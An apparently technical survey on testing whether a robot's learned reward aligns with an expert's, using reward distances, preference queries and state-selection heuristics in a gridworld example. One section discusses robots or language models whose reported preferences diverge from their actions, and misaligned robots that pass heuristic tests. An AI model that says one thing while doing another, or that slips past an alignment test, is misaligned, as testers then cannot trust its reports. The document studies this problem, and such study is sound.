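where π is any fixed policy and Vπ is its value under the reward in question. It then divides each adjusted reward by its length and measures how far apart the two are, from 0 to 2. If π is the expert's policy, the adjusted rewards are the scores from the polytope inequalities with their signs reversed. The expert's scores are (6.48, 1.80) and the careful robot's are (1.98, 1.80). The exact test checks that both of a robot's scores are positive, while STARC measures the angle between its scores and the expert's.

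The table gives each robot's EPIC and STARC distances from the expert. EPIC weights the five states and the end equally, and STARC uses the expert's policy. The last robot is the one from the previous section that dislikes the goal but heads there to end the episode.

| Robot | Its weights | Largest loss | EPIC distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | (−1, −5, 10) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
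| Hasty | (−1, −1, 10) | 6.48 | 0.30 | 1.70 |
| Loitering | (2, −10, 10) | 18 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Goal-averse | (−1, −2, −5) | 0 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

By both measures, the loitering robot is closer to the expert than the careful robot is, even though the careful robot is perfect and the loitering robot is the worst of the four. A robot's behaviour changes abruptly when a score crosses zero, and the loitering robot's rewards are only slightly on the wrong side of it. The goal-averse robot's scores are a quarter of the careful robot's, so the two rank all policies in this task the same way, and the STARC distance between them is zero. The EPIC distance is 0.94 because EPIC doesn't use the transitions, and the two robots might behave very differently in a building where they could avoid the goal.

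Both distances come with guarantees. Gleave and colleagues prove that a robot that is optimal under its own reward loses at most

16K ‖R‖ (1 − γ)⁻¹ × (EPIC distance),

where ‖R‖ is the size of the expert's reward and K measures how badly the chosen transitions cover the ones that the policies use. With equal weights in the example, K is 72 and the careful robot's bound is over 9,000. No policy in the example can lose more than 18. To certify a loss of at most 0.5, the distance would have to be below 0.00001. Choosing only plausible transitions makes K smaller, but the bound would still be far from useful here.

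Skalse and colleagues prove both an upper and a lower bound for STARC, so the worst-case loss is small if and only if the distance is small. Their worst case is stricter than a tester needs, because it includes policies that are not optimal for the robot. For example, the careful robot prefers the route through the hazard to waiting two steps at D2, while the expert prefers to wait. This disagreement contributes to the robot's distance of 0.46 but never affects what the robot does.

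A STARC distance can still give an exact test in a small task. The expert's scores are 0.27 from the nearest point where one of them reaches zero, so any robot closer than that to the expert has two positive scores and is aligned. The careful robot would fail this test. Once the tester has computed the scores, checking their signs is easier and more accurate.

The distances do better as rough indicators. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random tasks with 32 states. The loss from optimising the wrong reward had a correlation of 0.778 with EPIC and 0.856 with the version of STARC described above.

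### Newer comparisons of rewards

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show that the EPIC distance becomes unreliable when many transitions are missing from the sample. They shaped one reward at random 1,000 times and each time computed an adjusted value that shaping should not change. Its standard deviation was 0 with all transitions available, 2.84 with a third missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing. Their alternative, SRRD, averages over the transitions that are likely to be in the sample and was more stable.

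Missing transitions are normal for a robot that moves one step at a time. A 10 by 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of start, action and destination, and such a robot can experience fewer than 400 of them. A tester who can ask for the reward of any transition avoids these gaps, but a learned reward may be arbitrary for transitions that can't happen.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives a reason for caution even with good data. It examines four methods that repeatedly redesign a reward to train better policies, on ten simulated robot-arm tasks and four other simulated control tasks. The EPIC distance between the redesigned reward and the benchmark's own reward hardly predicted how well the trained policy did. The rank correlations were −0.08 on the arm tasks and +0.08 on the others, although they reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks. The methods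 improved the policies without bringing the rewards any closer to the benchmark's, as the goal-averse robot would lead us to expect.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) compares rankings instead of rewards. When there are no ties, its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is the share of trajectory pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. For three trajectories from S (the long route, the short route, and staying at D2 forever), the careful and goal-averse robots have the same ranking as the expert and score 1. The hasty robot scores 0.33 and the loitering robot −0.33.

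This puts the four robots in a sensible order, but the result depends on which trajectories are compared. Adding the route with a two-step wait lowers the careful robot's score to 0.67, and comparing only the long and short routes gives the loitering robot a perfect score. The coefficient has so far been more useful for designing rewards than for certifying them. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with 11 practitioners. Simulated landers reached the pad in 63% of runs when the people tuning the reward could see the coefficient, and in 20% when they couldn't. Each group had only five or six people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

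### Values that a robot has learned

The exact test with value samples assumes that the reported values are optimal under the robot's own reward. A trained robot's value function is usually a neural network's estimate, and in many training methods it estimates the value of the robot's current policy instead of the best one.

The tester can still recover the reward despite this second difference. The equation R′(s) = Qπ(s, a) − γ E[Vπ(s′)] holds for any policy π, so accurate values of a poor policy still give the right weights. But the right weights don't show that the policy is optimal. Suppose a robot has the careful robot's weights, but its training stopped too early and it still stays at D2 half the time. The tester would recover (−1, −5, 10) from its values and pass it, although its policy isn't optimal under those weights.

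Errors in the estimated values can distort the recovered reward. If every value is too high by the same amount, the effect is the same as potential shaping, and both scores are unchanged. But errors that vary from state to state don't cancel, and they can easily be larger than the rewards. With a discount of 0.99, a robot that loses one point at every step forever has a value of −100. A 1% error in each of two such values can change the recovered reward by almost 2 points, about twice the size of the reward itself.

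Nyanhongo and colleagues note that exact value functions are impractical to compute in large environments, so neural networks have to approximate them. Estimation can also distort comparisons of rewards. In a simulated arm-reaching task, Skalse and colleagues used sampling to estimate the STARC distance between a reward and a shaped version of it. The estimate was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. For the exact opposite of the reward, the estimate was 1.71. The estimates correctly placed the shaped version closer to the reward than its opposite, but a tester using them to check whether the reward and its shaped version were equivalent would have got the wrong answer.

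She can look for such errors by asking for more values than she needs. The rewards she recovers should be the same for every action in a state and across states with the same features. If they disagree by more than the robot's margin, she can't use the values to reach a verdict. Even if they agree, the values may share an error, especially in states the robot seldom visited in training.

If a robot always takes the action with the highest value in its own network, a direct comparison of action values avoids the problem. The estimates may be badly wrong as predictions of reward, but they determine what the robot does. Reading them in every state is therefore as conclusive as reading a deterministic policy, though it takes at least as many questions. Many robots use a separate network to choose actions, and for them even this comparison shows only which actions the value network scores highest.

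## What can a robot's preferences between trajectories certify?

Some robots can't report a reward or a value but can say which of two trajectories they prefer. Let Φ(A) be the discounted feature count of trajectory A. If a robot with weights w′ prefers A to B, then A has the higher total under its own reward, so

w′ · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0.

Each answer therefore gives the tester one linear inequality on the robot's weights, of the same kind as those that define the aligned reward polytope.

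In the example, two questions are enough. The first is whether the robot, starting at S, prefers the long route or the short one. If it answers "long", then 1.71d − 0.9h − 0.081g > 0. The second is whether, starting at D2, it prefers to leave at once or to wait one step first. If it answers "leave", then −0.9d + 0.09g > 0. These are the two inequalities of the polytope, so a tester who gets the right answers learns as much as one who checks the weights. The careful robot answers both correctly, the hasty robot gets the first wrong, and the loitering robot gets the second wrong because waiting is worth 11.9 to it and leaving 11.

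The robot must be allowed to report no preference, and that answer must count as a failure. If forced to choose, a robot with the all-zero reward might toss a coin for each question, and it would then pass both one time in four.

The trajectories also have to run to the end of the episode. If the tester shows only the first two states of each route, S and D1 against S and H, the right answer proves only that d > h. A robot with weights (−1, −2, 10) gives that answer and still takes the short route.

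### When the right answers prove alignment

For an exact preference test, Brown and colleagues require every set of weights that gives the right answer to all the questions to lie in the polytope. In their appendix, they require only that these weights lie in the aligned reward set, which is enough for a proof.

If transitions are deterministic and the expert has no ties, the tester can always meet this condition. For each inequality, she compares a trajectory that follows the expert's policy with one that deviates once and then returns to it. She removes the redundant inequalities and asks one question for each that remains. In a grid task with an island surrounded by water, Brown and colleagues needed only two questions. One checks whether the robot would rather reach the goal than cross more land, and the other whether it would rather cross land than water.

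The example required three reward samples but only two preference answers. Larger tasks may require more answers than reward samples, because they can have more non-redundant inequalities than features.

Preference questions can catch some robots that the weight test misses, because these robots' answers reflect the discount and features they actually use. The robot with weights (−1, −3, 10) and a discount of 0.8 passed the weight test, but when asked, it reports that it prefers the short route. The robot with the power socket at D2 prefers to wait there, so it fails the second question. The robot with the broken water detector also fails, provided it judges the two trajectories through the same detector.

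If the tester asks about every deviation in every state, she doesn't need to know the robot's features. If the robot answers correctly, no single deviation from the expert's policy is as good for it as following the policy, and the proof from the weight test applies. She needs the robot to share the expert's features only when she drops redundant questions. Suppose the socket is at D1 instead of D2, and the robot can also stay at D1. A question about staying at D1 is redundant by the expert's features, so the tester leaves it out. The robot answers the other two questions correctly but then stays at D1 forever.

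### When outcomes are random

In Theorem 1, Brown and colleagues list preferences among the kinds of access that allow exact verification, alongside weights, rewards and values. But in the proof they describe the preference test as an approximation of the polytope, and note that a single trajectory generally won't match the expected feature counts of a policy whose outcomes vary.

A robot can rank trajectories as the expert does and still choose a worse route when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the short route is flooded half the time and otherwise leads through another dry place. To the expert, the flooded version is worth −1.90 and the dry version 6.2, for an average of 2.15, so the long route is still better at 4.58. A robot with weights (−1, −3, 10) values the flooded version at 4.4 and the other two the same as the expert does. Both rank the dry short route first, the long route second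 and the flooded short route last. But the robot's average for the short route is 5.3, so it takes that route and loses an average of 2.43 by the expert's values.

The tester can try to expose this robot with stranger trajectories. She might ask whether it prefers the flooded route or a long route with some waiting at D2:

- With one step of waiting, the question catches this robot but still passes one with a hazard weight of −4.5, which also takes the short route.
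- With two steps of waiting, this question and the original one about D2 together rule out every misaligned robot, but they also fail the careful robot, which is aligned here.

Brown and colleagues expect that, in general, the set of passing weights similarly approaches a subset of the polytope as the tester adds questions. A pass can then be conclusive, but the test rejects some aligned robots.

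Skalse and colleagues explain why the problem arises. Consistent answers about single trajectories reveal only their order, and choosing between random outcomes also requires knowing how much better one is than another. They show that preferences over lotteries, meaning probability distributions over trajectories, supply this information. In the example, the tester can ask whether the robot prefers the long route or an even chance of the flooded and dry short routes. The answer gives

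1.26d − 0.45h − 0.081g > 0,

which is the correct inequality at S. The fourth case of Theorem 1 is therefore exact when transitions are certain, and exact for random transitions if the robot can compare lotteries.

Noisy answers can also reveal the size of a preference. Under the Boltzmann model that Skalse and colleagues analyse, a robot prefers A to B with probability

e^(βG(A)) / (e^(βG(A)) + e^(βG(B))),

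where G is the discounted total and β sets how consistent the robot is. With β = 1, the robot with a hazard weight of −3 would choose the long route over the flooded one about 54% of the time, and the dry short route over the long one about 83% of the time. From these frequencies the tester can work out differences of 0.18 and 1.62, and so predict that the robot will take the gamble. Perfectly consistent answers would have hidden this. But the calculation needs many repetitions and depends on the noise having this particular form.

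If the tester asks each question once, noise only adds error. With β = 1 and the original deterministic transitions, the careful robot would pass the two-question test about 75% of the time and the hasty robot 14%. The tester can reduce the error at D2 by comparing leaving at once with waiting seven steps. This gives the same inequality, but the difference for the careful robot grows from 1.8 to 9.4, so a wrong answer becomes very unlikely.

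### How many random comparisons are enough?

Brown and colleagues say that a logarithmic number of preferences over random trajectories is enough to represent the polytope accurately. They take this from Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, which derives the number of random comparisons needed to eliminate x% of the wrong rewards as

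k = log₂( 1 / (1 − x/100) ).

By this formula, seven comparisons eliminate 99% of the wrong rewards. The derivation assumes that the wrong rewards are finite in number and spread evenly over the possible comparisons, and that every comparison eliminates half of those that remain.

The first comparison may well eliminate half the candidate weights, but later ones usually don't. The weights that remain after several answers tend to be close to the expert's, so they all give the same answer to most random questions. If there are two features and the feature difference in each question points in a random direction, weights at an angle θ from the expert's give a different answer from the expert with probability θ/π. They therefore remain after k questions with probability (1 − θ/π)ᵏ. Averaged over all angles, the remaining share is 1/(k + 1), whereas the formula predicts 1/2ᵏ.

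| Share of weights still possible | Comparisons by the formula | Comparisons by the two-feature calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 9 |
| 1% | 7 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 999 |

*Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (Balcan and Long, 2012) proves a more general result about learning unknown weights from yes-or-no answers. For a broad class of question distributions, the number of random questions needed is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the share of new questions that the learned weights would answer wrongly. If the learner can choose each question based on the earlier answers, the number grows only a little faster than log(1/ε).

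Real trajectories are also unlikely to give evenly spread feature differences. Brown, Goo and Niekum themselves call random sampling of this kind infeasible in practice. In a simulated lava grid, Larian and colleagues found that random pairs of trajectories rarely differed in how much they touched the lava, so many of the comparisons gave the learner little information. A tester who knows the expert's reward doesn't need random comparisons, because she can compute which ones define the polytope.

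### Tests that are too strict

Adding questions can make a preference test worse. As we saw with STARC, the careful robot prefers the short route to a two-step wait at D2, while the expert prefers the wait. A test that includes this question fails the careful robot, even though the robot would never follow either trajectory.

A few such questions can exclude most aligned robots. Suppose the robot's dry and goal weights equal the expert's. Any hazard weight below −2.8 then gives perfect behaviour. But if the tester compares the hazard with waits of every length from one to six steps, only robots with a hazard weight between about −10.4 and −9.4 pass. To pass, a robot therefore needs nearly the same hazard weight as the expert, which alignment doesn't require.

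Brown and colleagues ran into this problem when they generated large numbers of random questions from an estimate of a person's reward. Comparisons between two bad trajectories made the tests so strict that almost no rewards passed. They suggest comparing optimal trajectories with random suboptimal ones instead. An aligned robot always passes these questions if transitions are certain, the expert has only one optimal action in each state, and both trajectories start in the same state. The expert's policy is then the robot's only optimal policy, so the robot prefers the expert's trajectory to any other from that state.

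The starting states matter because a robot doesn't choose where it starts. The robot with weights (−1, −3, 10) is aligned in the original example, but it would rather start in the hazard (a total of 6) than at S (a total of 4.58), while the expert would rather start at S. A test that included this comparison would fail the robot, even though the disagreement never affects its actions.

Questions about bad trajectories are still useful for checking consistency. If a robot prefers the long route to the short one, the short one to a long wait, and the long wait to the long route, no reward function can explain its answers. The tester can reject a robot with circular preferences like these without needing the expert's ranking.

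### Comparisons and other kinds of feedback

Larian and colleagues compared what different kinds of feedback reveal about a reward when a person teaches a robot. Their Propositions 1 to 3 show that, with unlimited feedback, preferences leave a smaller set of possible rewards than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do. The same inequalities hold when a robot answers a tester.

The proofs work because all these kinds of feedback are special cases of comparison. A demonstration ranks an optimal trajectory at least as high as any other from the same start. A correction ranks an improved trajectory above the one the robot followed. An emergency stop ranks staying in place above continuing. Unlimited comparisons include all of these, and they also rank pairs that the others leave out, such as two suboptimal trajectories or two with different starts. The set is strictly smaller only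 if at least one of these extra rankings adds information, and Larian and colleagues assume that one does.

Two of the published formulas need fixing. The formula for corrections includes every pair of trajectories from the same start in both orders, which would force all trajectories from that start to be equally good. The formula for emergency stops treats every stop as an improvement. The propositions hold if we include only feedback that agrees with the true reward.

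Emergency stops can reveal little in this example. Stopping the robot at S would leave it there forever, which is worth −10 to the expert, while the short route is worth −1.90. The expert would therefore have no reason to press the button, even when the robot was heading for the hazard.

Larian and colleagues drew 100 random sets of feedback at each of eight budgets, from one to twenty queries, in a small grid with two features. Demonstrations constrained the reward most at every budget, leaving the smallest region of possible rewards. Corrections and emergency stops levelled off with much larger regions. Comparisons came close to demonstrations from about fifteen queries. The researchers say in one place that comparisons overtake demonstrations as the budget grows, but this did not happen within the twenty queries they measured.

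Part of this advantage comes from counting each demonstration as one query, even though it covers a whole trajectory and compares the best action in each state along it with every alternative. In the example, one demonstration of the long route gives inequalities at both S and D2, which would take two comparisons to get. The comparisons in the experiment were also random, so we can't infer from the results how well a tester would do with carefully chosen ones.

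A smaller region can be worse for a tester. Unlimited comparisons exclude the careful robot's weights, which may help a learner that needs a reward for other environments but would be a false negative in a test of this one. Demonstrations can exclude too little. A rational robot that takes the long route might be indifferent and take the short one next time. If it truthfully says that it strictly prefers the long route, that rules out indifference.

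### Do the answers match what the robot does?

All the guarantees above assume that the robot answers truthfully and that the same reward determines its answers and its actions. This might be false even if nobody designed the robot to deceive. Suppose a language model answers the tester's questions while a separate network moves the robot. The language model may have learned that people dislike flooded floors and answer accordingly, whatever the other network has learned.

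The closest evidence comes from language models. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report the weights they give to different attributes when making choices. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary agents. Each agent faced one kind of choice, such as between two condos, and had random weights for five attributes. The training data contained 50 choices per agent but not the weights. They then estimated each model's actual weights from 50 new choices per agent, and separately asked the model to report them.

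The correlation between the reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models' reports weren't just guesses about what people usually want. After further training on correct reports for half the agents, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

These correlations are too low for an exact test. If the reported and actual weights followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that about 32% of the reported weights had the wrong sign, and a correlation of 0.75 would mean 23%. The loitering robot differs from an aligned one in the sign of its dry weight. Comparing two options may be easier than reporting numbers, but this experiment did not test whether models can predict their own choices.

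*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models state in response to abstract prompts with their decisions in detailed scenarios. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that those scenarios are hypothetical too. For example, a model that says it would divert a runaway trolley isn't controlling a real one. The same objection applies to a robot that compares two trajectories on a screen.

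In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. Each model chose from 900 pairs of questions and 720 pairs of professional tasks, naming its choice on the first line before starting work. The researchers cut off the professional tasks after 300 tokens, but the models didn't know this when they chose. The experiments recorded only these choices, so they don't measure a gap between words and actions. In earlier work that Wang and colleagues summarise, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their actions. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that different models state almost the same values but often behave differently from their own descriptions. If robots were like this, a preference test would give nearly all of them the same result.

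The way a tester asks about preferences also matters, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) is about how it shapes the gap between stated and revealed preferences. The order of the options strongly influenced several of the models Wang and colleagues tested, so a tester should ask each question in both orders. The more capable models had fewer circular preferences, which makes it more plausible that something like a reward function explains their choices. But even consistent answers can differ from what the model does when it isn't asked to choose.

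Making a robot carry out the trajectory it picks doesn't fully solve this problem, because following a trajectory it has just named is different from choosing actions in ordinary work. The tester can instead put the robot at S without asking anything and see which way it goes. If it says "long" and goes short, the tester can't rely on its answers to infer its policy. If its answers and actions agree, that is evidence but not proof that they always will. A slipping robot with the expert's weights would answer both questions correctly every time and still go through the hazard in 5% of its runs. By Proposition 1, no finite number of observed actions can rule out such a slip. A preference test can therefore prove alignment only if the tester has another reason to trust that the robot's answers match its actions, for example because the robot uses the same reward to rank trajectories and to plan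 its movements, and reliably carries out its plans.

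## Which states should a tester ask about, and how well do such tests work?

A tester who can't rely on a robot's reports can still ask the robot what it would do. If the robot is deterministic, asking in every state that has a suboptimal action is an exact test, but most tasks have too many such states, so she has to choose a few. Brown and colleagues propose three ways of choosing, which they call heuristics because a misaligned robot can give the right answer in every chosen state. Proposition 1 holds whichever states she chooses, so we assume for now that the robot never randomises.

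### Searching for the smallest test

The direct approach is to search for the smallest set of states that keeps the tester's errors within her limits, as Brown and colleagues describe in an appendix. Every misaligned policy in Π takes a suboptimal action in at least one state, and a test catches the policy if it includes such a state. In the example, the hasty robot goes wrong only at S and the loitering robot only at D2, so the smallest test that catches both asks about S and D2.

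This search soon becomes impossible. A task with 100 states has about 10³⁰ sets of states. Even if the tester considers only the 17 trillion sets of ten, a computer that checked a million per second would need 200 days. It would also have to compare each set with every policy in Π, and with four actions per state there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies.

If Π includes all of those policies, the tester must ask about every state that has a suboptimal action. A short test is possible only if she can rule out some policies in advance, for example by assuming that the robot is rational and that its reward depends on a few known features. A robot like that usually can't go wrong in only one state.

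### Small mistakes that add up

When the tolerance ε is above zero, the tester also needs a rule for which answers count as wrong. In their appendix, Brown and colleagues flag an action a in state s if that single action loses more than ε:

V∗(s) − Q∗(s, a) > ε.

With ε = 2, this rule never flags the loitering robot, because each step at D2 loses only 1.8, although the robot's total loss is 18. In general, a robot can lose just under ε at every step without being flagged, for a total loss of almost ε / (1 − γ), or 10ε when γ = 0.9.

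A stricter rule is to flag every action that loses more than ε(1 − γ). If a deterministic robot has no flagged action in any state, its total loss is at most ε. But this rule fails some aligned robots. With ε = 7, the limit is 0.7, so the test fails the hasty robot, which is aligned because it loses 6.48 once and nothing after that. No limit on single actions gives the right result for both this robot and the loitering one, because it would have to be at least 6.48 to pass the first and below 1.8 to fail the second.

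A test with Brown and colleagues' original rule can fail an aligned robot that randomises, though they say it never fails an aligned robot. Their claim is true of deterministic robots, because one that gives a flagged answer in state s takes that action every time and so loses more than ε from s. The slipping robot, which randomises, loses only 0.324 on average, well within a tolerance of 2, but it loses 6.48 when it slips. If the tester asks ten times at S, she fails this aligned robot 40% of the time.

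### Critical states

The simplest of the three heuristics comes from *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018), which defines a state as critical if the robot's choice of action there matters a great deal. A car on an empty road can drift slightly to either side without consequence, but it has to slow down at once if the vehicle in front brakes hard.

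Brown and colleagues build a test from this idea using the expert's action values, Q∗. For each state, the tester subtracts the average value of all the actions from the value of the best action. She then asks the robot what it would do in every state where the difference exceeds a threshold t. Once she has solved for Q∗, this takes little computation, since each state needs only one average and one subtraction.

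In the example, the difference at S is 4.58 − 1.34 = 3.24, and at D2 it is 8 − 7.1 = 0.9. With a threshold of 1, the tester asks only at S, and the loitering robot passes. As with the one-step rule, the problem is that little is at stake on any single visit to D2, but a robot can stay there forever.

With a threshold of 0, the tester asks in every state that has a suboptimal action, which is the exact test for deterministic robots. For thresholds in between, we can work out what a pass guarantees. If a state has m actions and is not critical, the losses of those actions average at most t, so no single one can lose more than mt. A deterministic robot that gives an optimal answer in every critical state therefore has a total loss of at most

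mt / (1 − γ).

With two actions, t = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is 20, only slightly more than the loitering robot's 18. To certify a loss of at most 0.5, the tester would need a threshold of 0.025. Asking in critical states therefore tests a deterministic robot approximately, but guaranteeing a small loss may require a threshold so low that the tester has to ask about most states.

Averaging over the actions can also hide a very bad action when there are many of them. Huang and colleagues divided a simulated car's steering into 200 possible actions. If one of 200 actions loses 100 points and the others lose nothing, the average loss is 0.5, so a threshold of 1 leaves that state out. A tester worried about rare disasters can compare the best action with the worst one instead. The guarantee then becomes t / (1 − γ), whatever the number of actions.

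### Letting the robot choose the states

Huang and colleagues instead calculated critical states from the robot's own action values, then showed a person what the robot does in them. The person looks for wrong actions, states that shouldn't be critical, and critical states that are missing.

The table lists three of the robots in the example, with the action each one takes and the best value minus the average, calculated using that robot's own reward.

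| Robot | At S | At D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.99, long | 0.90, go |
| Hasty | 0.81, short | 0.90, go |
| Loitering | 9.45, long | 4.50, stay |

With a threshold of 1, the loitering robot has two critical states, and the person sees at once that it stays at D2. The same threshold applied to the expert's values missed this robot. But the careful and hasty robots have no critical states at this threshold, so the person can't tell them apart. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would expose the hasty robot. Multiplying its weights by ten would also expose it, because the threshold is in the units of the robot's own reward, even though its behaviour wouldn't change.

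For robots that have no action values, Huang and colleagues treat a state as critical when the entropy of the action probabilities is low, meaning that the robot strongly favours a few actions. This works only if the robot acts randomly where its choice doesn't matter. A robot trained only to maximise reward may be almost deterministic, so all its states look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that also rewards randomness. Even then they found action values more reliable, because a policy can raise its entropy in ways that don't affect what happens, such as varying commands that exceed the simulator's limit and are clipped to the same value.

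In the first of their two studies with people, 72 participants judged policies for the video game Pong after seeing either a few of a policy's critical states or just the statement that it won 95% of the time. The researchers made up the sets of states themselves, with at most one error in each. Participants trusted a policy much less if it took a wrong action in a critical state, but not significantly less if a critical state was missing or superfluous. The hasty robot at a threshold of 1 would therefore be easy to overlook, because the sign of a problem is that S is missing.

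In the second study, 60 participants compared two trained driving policies. One crashed about once every 700 time steps and the other once every 640. If crashes were independent, a tester counting them would need about 1.3 million steps of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% false alarm rate. The worse policy failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one handled.

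Participants saw a one-minute drive, the policy's actions in random states, or its actions in ten critical states. To choose the ten, the researchers recorded 10,000 steps, kept the most critical tenth, grouped similar states and took the most critical from each group. Participants then said whether they would take control in various situations. Those who had seen critical states said they would take control significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one, while the other two groups' answers did not differ significantly between the policies. Trust ratings showed the same pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study compared only two policies, so it can't show how often people would accept a bad one.

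### The states behind the inequalities

Another way to choose states uses the aligned reward polytope. In the heuristic that Brown and colleagues call ARP-bb (aligned reward polytope, black box), the tester asks for the robot's action in the states that produced the non-redundant inequalities. With two features, the tester asks at most two questions, however large the grid.

This takes more computation than finding critical states. After solving for the expert's policy, the tester has to compute the feature counts by solving a set of linear equations for each feature, with one unknown per state. She then has to check whether each inequality is redundant. In a task with 10,000 states and four actions, that could mean solving 30,000 linear programs, although many of the inequalities are usually duplicates that she can delete first.

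However, a right action in a state doesn't prove that the state's inequality holds. The feature counts describe what happens if the robot takes an action and then behaves like the expert, but the robot chooses its action based on what it will actually do next, which may be different.

To see how this goes wrong, suppose that at D1 the robot can either go on to D2 or take a detour to G through two other dry places, where it has no choices. The detour is one step longer. For a robot that would afterwards behave like the expert, going on is better if

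−0.81d + 0.081g > 0.

This is 0.9 times the inequality at D2, so the tester needs only one of the two. If she keeps the one from D1, she asks at S and D1. The loitering robot takes the long route at S. At D1 it goes on towards D2, as the expert would, so that it can stay there. It passes the test but never reaches the goal.

The question at D1 is useless. A robot that wants to reach the goal soon and a robot that wants to spend as long as possible on dry floor both go on to D2. No rational robot strictly prefers the detour. The inequality from D1 separates these two kinds of robot perfectly if the tester can read their weights, but their actions at D1 are the same. If she keeps the inequality from D2 instead, the robot that wants to stay on dry floor fails.

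### Asking along whole trajectories

The third heuristic adapts an algorithm for teaching. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the smallest set of demonstrations from which a robot could learn an expert's task. Their algorithm is called Set Cover Optimal Teaching, or SCOT, and works as follows:

1. Compute the expert's policy, the feature counts and the non-redundant inequalities.
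2. From each possible starting state, generate trajectories that follow the expert's policy for a fixed number of steps.
3. For each trajectory, list the inequalities that it would reveal to a learner.
4. Pick the trajectory that reveals the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until all of them are covered.

To turn this into a test, the tester keeps the states of the chosen trajectories, hides the expert's actions, and checks which action the robot would take in each state. In the building with the detour, a trajectory from D1 gives only one of the two inequalities that matter, while the trajectory from S to the goal gives both. The algorithm therefore picks the trajectory from S. The tester checks the robot's actions at S, D1 and D2, and the loitering robot fails at D2.

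Asking along a complete trajectory repairs the flaw in ARP-bb, at least when transitions are certain and the expert has no ties. Suppose a rational robot gives the expert's action in every state from s to the end of the episode. Its own best total from s is then w′ · μπ∗(s, a), where a is the expert's action in s, because the robot really does continue as the expert would. If it took another action b instead, it could still continue as the expert would, so its best total would be at least w′ · μπ∗(s, b). The robot chose a, so

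w′ · μπ∗(s, a) ≥ w′ · μπ∗(s, b).

This is the inequality from the polytope, except that the two sides can be equal. If the chosen trajectories cover all the non-redundant inequalities, the expert's policy must be optimal under the robot's reward. A misaligned robot can still pass only if, in some state, it is indifferent between the expert's action and a worse one.

The cloned robot from the discussion of imitation is one of these. It goes on at D2 but stays in a second place that is exactly like D2. Both places have the same inequality, so the algorithm does not need to include the second place once a trajectory covers D2. The robot passes the test but loses 18 if somebody puts it in the second place. A robot with weights drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never be indifferent in this way, but a cloned robot can easily behave as if it were indifferent.

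The argument fails if the trajectories stop too early. A two-step trajectory from S visits only S and D1. It covers both inequalities, since the one at D1 is a multiple of the one at D2, but the loitering robot still passes. The argument also fails if the expert has several equally good actions in some state. An open grid usually has many shortest paths between two squares, so a robot can give a different answer from the expert's that is just as good. It would then leave the tested trajectory for states the tester didn't ask about.

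The guarantee that Brown and Niekum prove for SCOT is about teaching. They describe the algorithm as a (1 − 1/e)-approximation, but that figure (about 63%) is the standard one for covering as many inequalities as possible with a fixed number of trajectories. SCOT's goal is to cover all of them with as few trajectories as possible. The standard guarantee for that goal is that greedy selection needs at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times the minimum number of trajectories for n inequalities, or 2.93 times for ten.

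Their argument also relies on the claim that a learner loses nothing if its reward makes the expert's policy optimal and is not the same in every state. The weights (−1, −2.8, 10), which make the two routes tie, are a counterexample. A robot with these weights that splits its choices evenly between the routes, as Brown and Niekum assume for tied actions, loses 3.24.

The table compares the heuristics in the building that has the detour. The last column is for rational robots whose weights are drawn at random, with every direction equally likely. About 8% of such robots are aligned. Another 48% take the long route and then stay at D2.

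| Method | States asked about | Loitering robot | Share of misaligned robots that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical states, threshold 1 | S | passes | 52% |
| ARP-bb, keeping D1 | S, D1 | passes | 52% |
| ARP-bb, keeping D2 | S, D2 | fails | 0% |
| SCOT, trajectory to the goal | S, D1, D2 | fails | 0% |
| Critical states, threshold 0 | S, D1, D2 | fails | 0% |

The two versions of ARP-bb have the same length and use equivalent inequalities, but one catches every misaligned robot and the other misses half of them. When several states give the same inequality, the tester should prefer one where a robot that violates it would act differently. She can't identify such a state from the polytope alone, but she can by computing what a few such robots would do.

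### Results in grid worlds

Brown and colleagues first illustrate the heuristics in small grids where the robot has to avoid water or lava. In the island grid, where two preference questions were enough, an ARP-bb test needs at most two action questions. The answers are weaker evidence than preferences would be. A robot might avoid the water because its reward function penalizes water, or because it rewards being on land and gives the robot no reason to go to the goal.

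They then measured accuracy by testing robots with sampled rewards on many random grids, which varied in their numbers of states and features. In the main text, SCOT ranks above ARP-bb, with higher accuracy and fewer false positives. The wording of the ranking differs in an appendix, but we should expect the main text's order from the argument about complete trajectories. SCOT usually requires more questions, because the tester asks about every state along a trajectory, not only those that produced an inequality.

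The teaching experiments suggest roughly how many states a tester might ask about. Brown and Niekum ran the SCOT algorithm on 20 random grids of 81 squares, with eight features. Each demonstration was a single step, so it corresponds to one question in a test. SCOT chose 17 demonstrations on average, about a fifth of the number of squares, and took about a second per grid. A learner that saw these demonstrations chose a wrong action in 0.7% of the states.

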